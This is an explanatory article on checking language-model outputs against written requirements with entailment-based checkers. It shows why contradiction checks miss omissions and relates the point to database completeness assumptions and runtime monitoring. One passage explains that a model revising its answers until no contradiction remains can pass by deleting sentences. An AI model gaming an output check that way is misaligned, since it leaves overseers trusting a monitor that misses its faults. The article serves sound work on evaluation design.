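# Omission and Contradiction When Checking AI Outputs Against Requirements

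## How entailment is used to check an output against a requirement

Organisations that deploy language models write requirements for the models' outputs. A bank may list the disclosures its chatbot must make to customers, and a developer may publish the behaviour it expects of a model in every conversation. Nobody can check every output against every requirement by hand, so people use another program. A common method comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding what the truth of one text implies about the truth of another. The program flags an output if it contradicts the requirement and passes it otherwise.

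This kind of check can catch wrong statements in an output, but it is much worse at catching omissions of required content, which are common. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three human audits of AI-written clinical notes in which missing information made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors.

### Obligations and prohibitions

A requirement is a written statement of what an output must do, contain or avoid. An obligation requires something to be present in the output, and a prohibition requires something to be absent from it. Technical standards have long distinguished between the two. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), a memo that set the vocabulary of internet standards, defines MUST as an "absolute requirement" and MUST NOT as an "absolute prohibition". The weaker term SHOULD allows exceptions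 for good reasons, and MAY marks an item as optional, so leaving it out is never a fault in itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out a traditional scheme in which something is impermissible if and only if its negation is obligatory. Under this scheme, a ban on promising compensation is an obligation to leave the promise out. But the difference between obligation and prohibition matters when checking a text, because an output that doesn't mention compensation violates a requirement to promise it and satisfies a ban on promising it.

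Published requirements for AI systems often mix demands and prohibitions within a single paragraph. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against 118 behaviour statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's statement on refusals requires a brief apology and a brief statement of inability to comply, and prohibits preachiness and commentary about the assistant itself. A refusal can therefore fail by omitting required content or by including prohibited content. Other rule sets contain only one kind of requirement. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (2026) presents a benchmark of 225 user requests and nine policies. All nine policies are prohibitions, such as a ban on requesting access to session cookies. Saying nothing never violates a prohibition, so the benchmark cannot be used to test whether a checker notices omissions.

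Meeting a criterion in a grading rubric can lower a response's score. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, includes negative criteria, each of which describes a fault, and a response "meets" one by containing that fault. Anyone comparing scores across rubrics has to know which convention each one follows.

A small invented case has room for all of this. A shop uses a language model as an assistant to answer its customers, and gives it four requirements:

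- **R1:** say that refunds take 14 days.
- **R2:** tell the customer how to reach a person.
- **R3:** do not promise compensation.
- **R4:** give the safety line number if the customer reports an injury.

R1 and R2 are obligations and R3 is a prohibition. R4 is a conditional obligation that applies only to customers who report an injury. One customer reports a broken kettle and no injury. The assistant replies, "Sorry about your broken kettle. You can return it free of charge and your refund will arrive in 3 days."

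A person checking the reply against the list would find two faults: the refund time is wrong, and the reply gives the customer no way to reach a human. The reply complies with R3 because it offers only a refund, which returns the customer's own money. It complies with R4 because nobody was hurt. Real instructions to checkers cover the same kinds of fault. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, directs its judge to flag an agent that offers something its instructions prohibit or fails to make a required disclosure.

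### Premise, hypothesis and the three labels

An NLI checker takes one text, the premise, as true and tests a statement, the hypothesis, against it. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is, *contradiction* if it cannot be, and *neutral* otherwise.

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected about 570,000 sentence pairs in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They got most of the pairs by showing photo captions to crowd workers, who wrote one new sentence for each label. The instructions included an example for each label, all with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

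| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "There are animals outdoors." | entailment | dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors |
| "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." | neutral | the dogs may be puppies or not, and the caption mentions no stick |
| "The pets are sitting on a couch." | contradiction | the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time |

How strict the labels are depends on the instructions given to annotators. Bowman and colleagues let their workers use what they knew about the world. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (Keinan and Tsarfaty, 2026) describes a Hebrew NLI dataset whose annotators were told to judge from the premise alone and warned that "sounds likely" is not entailment.

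Calling two sentences contradictory also assumes that they describe the same thing. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence that reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and another that reports a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The two sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking, which is why the dataset ties both sentences of a pair to one scene. In the kettle case, a statement that the refund arrives in 3 days contradicts a refund time of 14 days because both concern this shop's refund for this kettle.

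Most requirements are commands, so they need some conversion before they fit the format. Gubelmann, Kalouli and colleagues (2023), in *When Truth Matters*, argue that a command is neither true nor false and so cannot entail or contradict anything. They also found that MNLI, a dataset of 433,000 pairs on which many NLI models train, contains commands and questions. In one pair, "Happy Hanukkah, everybody!" is labeled as entailing "Everyone, have a happy Hanukkah!" A model trained on such data will label a raw command, but it is hard to know what the label means.

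The solution is to turn the command into a statement that is true of any output that complies. "Tell the customer how to reach a person" becomes "The reply tells the customer how to reach a person." The statement has to describe the output, not restate the rule. "The assistant must tell the customer how to reach a person" stays true whatever the assistant writes, because obligations, unlike necessities, can be violated (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The checker can then take the reply as the premise and test each requirement as a hypothesis, or take the requirement as the premise and test the reply. The choice affects which errors it finds.

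People often use the word "contradiction" more loosely than the definition allows. *EVA-Bench* has its judge decide whether the assistant acted in a way that "contradicts" its instructions, and lists a skipped verification step among the things to flag. In *Lessons from the Use of Natural Language Inference (NLI) in Requirements Engineering*, Fazelnia, Koscinski and colleagues (2024) used NLI to sort software requirements into classes, and labelled a pair a contradiction whenever the requirement did not belong to the class in question. One of their examples pairs a requirement to prevent unauthorized connections with a description of privacy requirements, although the first does not rule out the second. A checker built on the loose sense may flag some omissions that a strict one would pass, so anyone who relies on a contradiction check should find out which sense it uses.

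### Classifiers and judges

The checker may be a small classifier that developers have trained on labelled pairs. It reads the two texts together and returns one of the three labels. *Atomic-SNLI* (2026) reports results for four of these classifiers, and each labels between 91% and 93% of sentence pairs correctly. One of the four has only 33 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so it needs very little computing power to run. Accuracy on single sentences may not carry over to long documents. The premises in Bowman and colleagues' dataset average about 14 words, and most policies are far longer.

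The alternative is a judge, a language model prompted to assess another model's output. The prompt can specify an NLI label as the answer, but often it doesn't use the terms of entailment. With one prompt in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), the judge must list every constraint in an instruction, check each in turn, and answer "True" only if the output satisfies all of them. The judges in Ahmed and colleagues' audit return a true-or-false rating for each behaviour statement, with an explanation and a confidence score. A judge can check an output against a command without first converting the command into a statement, but a "True" alone does not show whether the judge found the required content or merely found nothing wrong.

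Judges are not necessarily better at assigning the labels. Keinan and Tsarfaty prompted two commercial models, gemini-3.5-flash-lite and gpt-5.4-mini, to label 315 Hebrew pairs. The models scored 0.788 and 0.728 on macro-F1, which weighs the three labels equally and reaches 1 for perfect agreement with the dataset, while two human annotators scored 0.822 and 0.890. Contradiction was the hardest label for both people and models, which matters for any check that depends on that label alone.

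Some systems use both kinds of checker. In *VERDI* (2026), a judge picks out the claims in an output and marks each one as, for example, verified, fabricated or not found in the source. One version then runs the 33-million-parameter classifier over the judge's reasoning to test whether each step entails or contradicts the verdict.

### Counting the errors

An omission is required content or action missing from the output, while a commission is an error present in it, such as added or altered content. In the kettle reply, the missing way to reach a person is an omission and the wrong refund time is a commission. Fox and colleagues built their test set on this division by taking clean clinical notes and either removing one fact or adding or altering one. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which covers errors in written chains of reasoning, further divides commissions into contradictions and hallucinations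 (invented content).

The checker also makes errors. It can fail to flag an output that breaks a requirement (a missed violation) or flag an output that meets its requirements (a false alarm).

| | Checker flags the output | Checker passes the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output breaks a requirement** | correct detection | missed violation |
| **Output meets its requirements** | false alarm | correct pass |

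Each row of the table yields a rate:

- detection rate = correct detections ÷ (correct detections + missed violations)
- false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct passes)

Many papers, including *Critical or Compliant?*, call these the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. Each rate uses only the counts in its own row, so neither changes just because violations become more or less common.

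A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, since a checker that flags every output will catch every omission. One of the judges that Fox and colleagues tested had to check notes for both accuracy and completeness and answer yes or no. It flagged 40.3% of the notes with an omission but also 31.8% of the clean notes, so the detection rate alone would overstate how well it identified omissions.

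False alarms can also be reported as an average count rather than a rate. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a test in which language models repaired draft answer keys. Some keys lacked two valid entries, some had two wrong entries added, and some were clean. The test averages false alarms per clean key, and the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, proposed 5.46 unneeded additions per clean key. This figure is not a false-alarm rate as defined by the formula above, which can never exceed 1.

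### The kettle reply, requirement by requirement

With the reply as the premise, the four requirements come out as follows.

| Requirement | Kind | What the reply contains | Contradiction? | Does the reply comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: refunds take 14 days | obligation | a refund time of 3 days | yes | no |
| R2: how to reach a person | obligation | nothing on this | no | no |
| R3: no promise of compensation | prohibition | nothing on this | no | yes |
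| R4: safety line number if the customer reports an injury | conditional obligation | nothing on this | no | yes |

The refund cannot both arrive in 3 days and take 14, so the reply contradicts R1. The reply doesn't mention anything covered by R2, R3 or R4, so it contradicts none of them. But it still breaks R2, while complying with R3 and R4.

A checker that flags only contradictions therefore finds one of the two violations. Its detection rate is 50% when counted by requirement, and it raises no false alarms. It seems to do better when counted by reply, because it flags the faulty reply, but it does so only because the refund time is wrong. If the shop corrects "3 days" to "14 days" and changes nothing else, the new reply contradicts none of the four requirements and the checker passes it, though the customer still has no way to reach a person.

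Flagging every omission instead would catch the fault under R2, but it would also raise false alarms on R3 and R4, where the assistant was right to leave the matter out. The checker needs a way to fail the reply on R2 and pass it on R3 and R4, even though the reply contains nothing about any of them.

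## Why leaving something out does not contradict a requirement

The kettle reply breaks R2 because it gives the customer no way to reach a person, yet a contradiction check passes it on R2. A more accurate classifier would not help, because the result follows from what contradiction means. The argument takes three steps:

1. A text contradicts a requirement only if no situation makes both of them true.
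2. If a text is silent on some matter, its sentences can all be true whichever way that matter stands.
3. So if a text is silent on something required, some situation makes both the text and the requirement true, and the check does not flag it.

Step 1 is the strict logical definition of contradiction from *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008). For step 2, suppose the assistant had sent the same two sentences and then added a phone number. In that situation, the kettle is broken, the return is free, the refund arrives in 3 days, and the customer knows how to reach a person. Everything in the actual reply is then true, as is the statement that R2 calls for, and one such situation is enough to rule out a contradiction.

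De Marneffe and colleagues also collected 131 real contradictions from news articles, Wikipedia and other sources, and sorted them into seven types. The largest type, at 29%, was a mismatch between numbers, like the wrong refund time in the kettle reply. Others depended on negation, antonyms or world knowledge. In every type, something in one text clashes with something in the other. When a reply leaves out a phone number, it contains nothing about the number that could clash with the requirement.

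Noticing that a text fails to support a statement is easier than noticing that the text contradicts it. In one of de Marneffe and colleagues' examples, a report describes police defusing rockets while some 100 people were working inside a plant, and the hypothesis is that 100 people were injured. A reader quickly sees that the report mentions no injuries, but to find the contradiction, the reader must also work out that defused rockets cannot go off and hurt anyone.

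### Deleting sentences never creates a contradiction

The definition has a further consequence: nobody can make an output contradict a requirement by deleting sentences from it. Let T be the set of sentences in the output and H the statement that the requirement supplies. Let M(T) be the set of situations in which every sentence in T is true, and M(H) the set of situations in which H is true. The output contradicts the requirement when these two sets have no situation in common:

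M(T) ∩ M(H) = ∅

Suppose we delete one or more sentences from T and call what remains T′. Any situation that makes all of T true also makes all of T′ true, so M(T) is a subset of M(T′). If T does not contradict H, at least one situation belongs to both M(T) and M(H). That situation also belongs to M(T′), so T′ does not contradict H either.

An empty output has no sentences that could be false, so M(∅) contains every situation. The output can contradict a requirement H only if M(H) is empty, as with "refunds take exactly 3 days and exactly 14 days". It therefore passes a contradiction check on every requirement that could be true.

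The proof relies on a property of classical logic that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* calls monotony, which means that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. Contradicting H means entailing that H is false, so if the shorter text contradicted H, the longer text would too.

Real contradictions often depend on background knowledge as well as the two texts. Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008), in *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not*, write this as (K ∧ T) ⊨ ¬H, meaning that the text T and the knowledge K together entail that the statement H is false. The proof still works as long as K stays the same when sentences are removed from T. The only change is that an empty output can contradict a requirement that K alone rules out. For example, if the checker knows that the shop has no telephone, even a blank reply contradicts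 "the customer can phone the shop".

The kettle reply makes a simple test. Without its refund sentence, all that remains is "Sorry about your broken kettle."

| Version of the reply | Requirements it breaks | Requirements it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| original | R1, R2 | R1 |
| refund sentence deleted | R1, R2 | none |
| everything deleted | R1, R2 | none |
| refund time corrected to 14 days | R2 | none |
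| refund time corrected and phone number added | none | none |

Deleting the sentence removes the wrong refund time but leaves the reply with none, so it still breaks R1, now by omission. The detection rate, counted by requirement, falls from one in two to zero. The check also gives a blank reply the same result as a reply that meets every requirement.

This matters most when developers use the check as a target. If they have a model revise its answer until no contradictions remain, deleting a sentence that contradicts a requirement always works as well as correcting it, and takes less effort. If they rank answers by how many requirements each one contradicts, an answer with sentences removed can never rank below the full version.

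The proof applies to deleting whole sentences whose meaning doesn't depend on other sentences. Deleting the word "not" from "we do not pay compensation" can create a contradiction, and deleting a sentence can change what "it" refers to in the next one. The proof also assumes that the labels are correct. A trained classifier may wrongly label a reply as a contradiction when it only omits something required, but a developer can't rely on such mistakes to find omissions.

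### Forms, logs and the completeness assumption

Much ordinary software treats a missing entry as a "no". If an airline's database has no entry for a flight between two cities, the booking system treats the flight as nonexistent. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named this the closed-world assumption, under which a system takes the negation of a basic positive fact as true if it cannot prove that fact from the database. Under the open-world assumption, a fact missing from the database may be either true or false.

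Reiter illustrates the difference with a database of four teachers and three students. Four entries record who teaches whom, and two of the teachers, c and d, have no entry for student B. If a user asks who does not teach B, an open-world system returns nobody, because no entry states that c or d does not teach B. A closed-world system returns c and d, which is what most people would expect. To get that answer from an open-world system, someone would also have to enter the eight negative facts, twice as many as the positive ones.

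Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, described the rule of inferring that P is false if every possible proof of P fails. Clark justified the rule by showing that every negative conclusion it yields follows from a "completed" database, in which the stored clauses count as full definitions and not just as some of the facts.

Under the rule, a checker that finds no way to reach a person in the kettle reply would conclude that the reply does not give one. That conclusion contradicts R2, so the check catches the omission. The deletion proof no longer applies because a completeness assumption makes reasoning non-monotonic, meaning that adding a clause can invalidate an earlier conclusion, as Poole and Mackworth (2023) explain in *Complete Knowledge Assumption*. Adding a phone number to the reply removes the contradiction, and deleting the number brings it back.

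So leaving something out can count as denying it, but only where the completeness assumption is reasonable. Reiter writes that this assumption "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". Someone who is unsure whether teacher a teaches student C can't just leave that entry out, because the system would conclude that the answer is no.

A filled-in form often meets this condition, because it has a field for each item and the person filling it in knows that a blank will count. An action log meets it if the software records every action of the relevant kind. If an agent must verify a customer's identity and a complete log contains no verification, the agent did not do it. But if the log covers only calls to other software, and the agent verified the customer by asking a question in the chat, concluding that the agent skipped verification would be a false alarm.

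Ordinary prose usually does not meet the condition. The kettle reply does not mention a warranty, a repair service or a telephone line, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that the shop has none of them. Writers mention what seems relevant, so what a letter or summary leaves out is poor evidence about the world.

The closed-world assumption can also make a consistent text inconsistent. Suppose the assistant writes, "We will refund your card or send you a voucher." This doesn't prove that the shop will refund the card or that it will send a voucher, so a closed-world checker adds that it won't refund the card and that it won't send a voucher. These additions contradict the original sentence, and an inconsistent premise contradicts every requirement on the list. Reiter gives this problem in symbols (the database contains only "Pa or Pb") and proves that it cannot arise in a consistent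 Horn database, where each clause contains at most one unnegated basic statement. Assistants' replies often contain "or", so a checker can't rely on that guarantee.

*Bridging the Gap Between OWL and Relational Databases* (Motik, Horrocks and Sattler, 2009) compares how the same requirement works under the two assumptions. A tax application requires every person to have a social security number. If a clerk adds a person without a number, a relational database rejects the entry. OWL, a language for describing knowledge on the web, raises no error. It treats the requirement as a fact about the world and infers that the person has a number that nobody has entered yet.

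A contradiction check treats R2 much as OWL treats the missing number. The reply could be part of a situation in which the requirement holds, so the check finds no contradiction. Motik and colleagues do not recommend assuming complete data everywhere, because some uses have to work with incomplete information. For example, an official can work out that married people qualify for a tax cut without knowing their spouses' names. Motik and colleagues instead let the designer mark particular rules as checks on the data and leave the others as ordinary statements about the world. A developer checking outputs could likewise assume completeness for refund times and contact details, but not for everything else a reply might mention.

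### Implied denials and rival values

People can also deny something by choosing not to mention it. Suppose a customer asks, "Can I phone you or email you?" and the assistant answers, "You can email us." Most customers would conclude that they can't phone. This is a conversational implicature, a conclusion the listener draws from what the speaker chose to mention. The answer doesn't mention phoning, but it still seems to conflict with a requirement to tell customers that they can phone.

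Under the strict definition there is no contradiction, because the shop could have both an email address and a phone line. But de Marneffe and colleagues argue that useful systems need a looser definition, under which two sentences contradict each other if they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". They count "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" as a contradiction, even though each might have sold the other a boat. A checker that used the looser definition and could see the customer's question might flag the answer about email.

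This kind of inference would catch some omissions, but only where the conversation has led the customer to expect an answer. The kettle customer did not ask how to reach a person, so the reply implies nothing about it. Many disclosures are mandatory because customers would not know to ask for them, and the inference would miss those. An implicature is also easy to cancel. The assistant could add "and you can phone us too" without contradicting its first sentence.

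Even under the looser definition, most unsupported statements do not contradict the text. Annotators who followed it found 72 contradictions among the 800 pairs of text and hypothesis in the test set of RTE-3, a public competition in recognising entailment. De Marneffe and colleagues describe the RTE datasets as balanced between entailments and non-entailments, so about 400 pairs were non-entailments. In roughly four out of five of those, the text neither supported nor contradicted the hypothesis.

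A contradiction check does much better when the output replaces the required value with a wrong one, as the kettle reply does with the refund time. Ritter and colleagues explain that this works when only one value can be true. "Mozart was born in Salzburg" contradicts "Mozart was born in Vienna" because a person has only one birthplace, but "Mozart visited Salzburg" is compatible with "Mozart visited Vienna" because a person can visit any number of cities.

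A particular refund takes only one length of time, so two different figures for it contradict each other. A shop can be reached in several ways, so giving one of them doesn't deny the others. If the shop required the assistant to give a phone number and the assistant gave only an email address, the reply would break the requirement without contradicting it.

Recognising a rival value also takes background knowledge. Ritter and colleagues automatically searched statements from 117 million web pages for pairs that appeared contradictory and found, to their surprise, that most were consistent. For example, the birthplaces "Salzburg" and "Austria" for Mozart are compatible because Salzburg is in Austria, and the John Smith born in 1997 is a different person from the one born in 1883. The shop's checker would likewise need to recognise that "3 days" is the same as "72 hours", and that a refund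 arriving 3 days after the shop receives the kettle may also arrive 14 days after the customer posted it.

None of this undermines the argument about silence, because stating a value that conflicts with the required one is an error of commission. The check finds the contradiction in the sentence that states the value. If that sentence is deleted, the check no longer finds a contradiction.

### Exceptions and retractions

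The deletion proof assumes classical logic, but people do not always read that way. Suppose the assistant writes, "Refunds arrive in 3 days. Refunds for kettles take 14 days." Most readers would treat the second sentence as an exception to the first and conclude that kettle refunds take 14 days, as R1 requires. Without the second sentence, they would apply the 3-day rule to kettles, so deleting it would create a contradiction with R1.

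Retractions work the same way. An assistant may promise a customer £20 for their trouble, and the promise stands unless the assistant then writes that the offer was a mistake and the shop cannot pay it.

This kind of reasoning is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn its conclusions, and most logics for it violate monotony (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Classical logic handles the kettle example badly because it treats the two sentences as inconsistent, and an inconsistent text contradicts every requirement, including the ones about compensation and the safety line. So the objection is right, and the deletion result does not hold for texts that contain exceptions or corrections.

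But this does little to help a checker find omissions. Deleting a sentence can create a contradiction in this way only if the sentence blocked a conclusion that would otherwise follow from a remaining statement, such as the general rule about 3 days or the promise of £20. The check then flags the remaining statement. The kettle reply contains no general rule or earlier promise about contact details, so omitting what R2 requires still contradicts nothing. A blank output can't create this kind of contradiction either, because it contains no statements.

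### Statements about the world and statements about the text

A more basic objection is that it seems strange to call a false statement about a text compatible with that text. "The reply tells the customer how to reach a person" is a statement about the reply. The kettle reply gives no such information, so the statement is false.

In standard NLI, the checker treats the premise as a true description of the world. When the kettle reply is the premise, the checker assumes that the customer can return the kettle free of charge and that the refund will arrive in 3 days. It does not assume that the assistant wrote only two sentences, so the premise is compatible with a longer message that also contained a phone number.

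A different premise does include the fact that the reply contains nothing else: "The complete reply is: 'Sorry about your broken kettle. You can return it free of charge and your refund will arrive in 3 days.'" This premise describes the whole reply and rules out a phone number, so it contradicts the statement that the reply tells the customer how to reach a person.

The hypothesis can likewise be about the world or about the text, which gives four combinations. Here is the result for the kettle reply under each.

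| What the checker takes as true | "The customer can reach a person by phone" | "The reply tells the customer how to reach a person" |
|---|---|---|
| what the reply's sentences describe | neutral | neutral |
| that these sentences are the complete reply | neutral | contradiction |

Exposing the omission requires changing both the hypothesis and the premise. The hypothesis must be about the reply instead of the shop, and the premise must establish that the reply contains nothing else. Changing only the premise is not enough, because someone could know every word of the reply without knowing whether the shop has a telephone.

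When the premise is the complete reply, the checker can tell R2 from R3 even though the reply mentions neither subject. The premise contradicts R2, "the reply tells the customer how to reach a person", and entails R3, "the reply does not promise compensation". The checker also judges R4 correctly if the premise includes the customer's message, which reports no injury. An empty output now fails, because "the complete reply is blank" contradicts both R1 and R2.

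This is consistent with the deletion proof, which compares a set of statements with a smaller set of the same statements. Shortening the quotation inside "the complete reply is ..." instead produces a different claim about what the assistant wrote, and the new claim can contradict things the original did not.

Database researchers drew the same distinction. Reiter later argued, as Motik and colleagues recount, that a rule such as "every person has a social security number" describes which database states are allowed, not the world itself. A relational database checks the rule against the tables it holds, whereas reasoning in OWL takes into account every world that the data leave possible.

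The completeness assumption is also much safer for the text than for the shop, because a checker usually has the whole reply but rarely knows everything about the shop. The assumption can still fail if the program that sends replies to the checker cuts off long ones, or if the customer can see things that the checker can't. For example, the phone number might be in an earlier message, an attachment or the footer of the chat window. The shop has to decide which of these count as part of the reply before it treats an absence as a violation.

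A trained classifier may still not follow this distinction. Bowman and colleagues built their dataset from photo captions, so its premises describe scenes rather than documents. A classifier trained on these pairs may respond unpredictably to a hypothesis about a document, such as one that begins "The reply". A judge can be prompted to check directly whether the reply contains a particular item.

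### Outputs that are not finished

In the cases so far, the assistant has finished writing before the check begins. An agent handling a refund might look up the order, verify the customer's identity, pay the refund and then send contact details. If the check runs halfway through, the agent has not yet told the customer how to reach a person, but it has not broken R2 because it can still send those details.

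Computer scientists have studied this problem for decades. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. They define two classes of property:

- **Safety:** if a run violates the property, some finite beginning of that run already makes the violation irreversible, whatever happens next.
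- **Liveness:** every finite beginning of a run has at least one continuation that satisfies the property.

Informally, a safety property rules out a "bad thing" and a liveness property requires a "good thing" to happen eventually. A ban on promising compensation is a safety property because the agent breaks it at an identifiable moment and cannot undo the promise. "Tell the customer at some point how to reach a person" is a liveness property because the agent could still send the number in its next message, however long it has delayed.

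Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the rule "verify the customer's identity, and pay no refund before that" has a safety part that forbids paying before verifying and a liveness part that requires the agent to verify eventually. An agent that does nothing satisfies the safety part but fails the liveness part.

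According to the programming newsletter Computer Things, a system that "just sits there and does nothing" satisfies every safety property, much as an empty output passes every contradiction check. The claim about safety properties is not quite true under the formal definition. Alpern and Schneider count "the value of x differs in any two successive states" as a safety property, and an idle system violates it. An obligation with a deadline is another exception. If an agent must give contact details within ten minutes of the customer's first message, missing the deadline is irreversible, so the rule is a safety property, and an idle agent breaks it.

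Runtime verification, the practice of checking a program's behaviour as it runs, turns these ideas into verdicts. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, use three. Given what a monitor has seen so far, the verdict on a property is:

- **true** if every possible continuation satisfies the property;
- **false** if no possible continuation satisfies it;
- **inconclusive** otherwise.

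The paper's main example is a rule for C++ programs that no parallel thread may start until initialisation has finished. The verdict is inconclusive until either a thread starts, which makes it false, or initialisation finishes, which makes it true whatever the program does later. The same three verdicts would apply to an agent that must not pay a refund until it has verified the customer.

This scheme treats obligations and prohibitions in opposite ways. A monitor can confirm that the agent has given the contact details as soon as it does so, but can't report a failure to give them while the run continues. It can report a violation of the ban on promising compensation immediately, but can't confirm compliance while the agent can still make a promise.

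A contradiction check on the kettle reply works like a monitor checking an unfinished run. It flags the reply only if no further information could reconcile it with the requirement. That test makes sense while more text may be coming, but it is the wrong test for an obligation once the assistant has stopped writing.

Once a run ends, no continuations remain. Alpern and Schneider represent a finished run by repeating its final state forever. If the agent stops without giving the contact details, the resulting infinite run never contains them, so the agent has definitely violated the obligation. If it stops without having promised compensation, it has definitely complied with the ban.

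A monitor can also give more informative verdicts before the run ends. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, replace "inconclusive" with "possibly true" and "possibly false". An "eventually" property that the program has not yet satisfied is possibly false, and an "always" property that it has not yet violated is possibly true. Partway through the refund, the requirement to give contact details would therefore be possibly false, and the requirement not to make a promise would be possibly true. When the run ends, the developer can drop "possibly" from both verdicts.

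Some obligations never reach a final verdict while the system keeps running. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a property that requires something to happen infinitely often. Any finite record could go on to satisfy or violate it, so the three-valued monitor stays inconclusive forever. If a service never closes, the same is true of a rule that every customer message must eventually get an answer. To get a verdict, the shop has to set an end point, such as the close of each conversation, or a deadline, such as one hour after each message. If the hour passes without an answer, the monitor can report a violation while the service is still running.

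## What the neutral label covers

A runtime monitor returns "inconclusive" when the record so far doesn't settle whether a requirement is met. The closest equivalent in NLI is the neutral label. A correct checker labels the kettle reply neutral on R2, R3 and R4, but the reply breaks R2 and complies with R3 and R4. A developer therefore can't tell from the label alone whether a reply meets a requirement.

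### A class for whatever remains

The instructions for annotators define neutral mostly as whatever the other two labels don't cover. For the SNLI dataset, Bowman and colleagues asked workers to write one caption that is "definitely" true of the photo, one that is "definitely" false, and one that "might be" true. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used the same scheme to build MNLI from ten kinds of English, including telephone calls, government reports and fiction. For neutral, they asked for a sentence that "might be correct", and they describe the class as the one "where neither condition applies".

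The phrase "might be correct" literally covers entailed statements too, because anything that must be true can be true. The instruction works only because the workers had a separate box for definitely correct statements. Later definitions focus more on missing information. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people's labels vary, prompts a model to answer "neutral" when the premise does not provide enough information to decide whether the hypothesis is true.

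The formal definition is that the premise is compatible both with the hypothesis and with its negation. As *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) puts it, the hypothesis "can be both True and False" when the premise is true. With M(T) again standing for the situations in which every sentence of the text T is true, T is neutral toward H when both of these hold:

M(T) ∩ M(H) ≠ ∅

M(T) ∩ M(¬H) ≠ ∅

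The first line rules out contradiction and the second rules out entailment. For R2, a longer message that adds a phone number satisfies the first line, and the assistant's actual reply satisfies the second.

If we replace H with its negation, the two lines swap places. A text that is neutral toward a statement is therefore also neutral toward its negation. So a reply that never mentions compensation is labeled neutral whether the requirement is to promise compensation or not to promise it.

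### Three logical readings

*Reverse-engineering NLI* (Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) compares three ways of writing the labels in logic. In the table, a is the premise and b is the hypothesis. The box □ means "in every possible situation" and the diamond ◇ means "in at least one possible situation".

| Reading | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | a → b | a → ¬b | ¬(a → b) ∧ ¬(a → ¬b) |
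| Strict conditional | □(a → b) | □(a → ¬b) | ◇(a ∧ b) ∧ ◇(a ∧ ¬b) |
| Existential import | ◇a ∧ □(a → b) | ◇a ∧ □(a → ¬b) | every other pair |

Some NLI papers define the labels using the material conditional, the "if ... then" of elementary logic. Under that definition, no pair can be neutral. A neutral pair would require both a → b and a → ¬b to be false. The first is false only when a is true and b is false, and the second is false only when a and b are both true, so b would have to be true and false at once.

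This reading is flawed because it considers only the actual facts. The reply does not tell the customer how to reach a person, so on this reading it would count as contradicting R2. That seems to be the answer the shop wants, but the checker would need to know already whether the reply meets the requirement.

The other two readings depend on all possible situations. They agree with the formal definition above for any premise that could be true, and differ from each other only when the premise cannot be true. If an assistant writes that a refund takes exactly 3 days and exactly 14 days, the text both entails and contradicts every requirement under the strict conditional, but is neutral toward every requirement under existential import, which requires a possible premise.

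Blanck and colleagues suspected that trained models follow existential import, because every SNLI premise is a caption of a real photo and so describes something possible. They tested this by recombining sentences. Under the strict conditional, if a contradicts b, then b contradicts a. Existential import guarantees only that b does not entail a, because the swapped pair may be neutral if b is impossible.

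To get more combinations, they had a language model write new hypotheses for existing SNLI hypotheses. They then built pairs whose labels are at least partly determined by the original labels, and ran them through a classifier trained on SNLI and some of the generated data. The main results cover cases where the classifier had labelled the original pairs correctly.

When Blanck and colleagues swapped the sentences in 3,023 contradictory pairs, the classifier labelled 79.5% of the results contradiction, 20.1% neutral and 0.4% entailment. The strict conditional reading predicts contradiction, so its prediction held in 79.5% of cases. Existential import also allows neutral, which raises its figure to 99.6%. Longer chains of sentences gave similar results, and in one pattern the figures were 74.3% for the strict conditional and 99.9% for existential import. Blanck and colleagues conclude that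 existential import fits the classifier better, but say they can't yet fully separate the two readings.

The gap is less impressive than it looks, because existential import rules out only one label here. A classifier that chose at random between contradiction and neutral would always satisfy it. Wording also contributed to the gap. The researchers read 50 of the swapped pairs that were labeled neutral, and in 25 of them the swap had put "The man" in the first sentence and "A man" in the second, which makes it less clear that both sentences are about the same person.

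The swapped neutral pairs matter more for checking requirements. If a and b can both be true, their order doesn't matter, so swapping a neutral pair whose premise can be true should never produce a contradiction. Yet the classifier labelled 8.7% of 2,800 such pairs as contradictions. Changes like the one from "A man" to "The man" may explain some of these, but a developer can't count on a classifier to apply any of the three definitions consistently.

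### What neutral can mean for a requirement

The table shows six situations where a requirement check can return "neutral". In each, the premise includes what the reply's sentences describe, but not the fact that the reply contains nothing else. The quoted sentences are invented additions to the kettle reply.

| Situation | Example | Does the reply comply? |
|---|---|---|
| silence on an obligation | R2: the reply gives no way to reach a person | no |
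| partial fulfilment | R2: "Our staff are here on weekdays", with no number or address | no |
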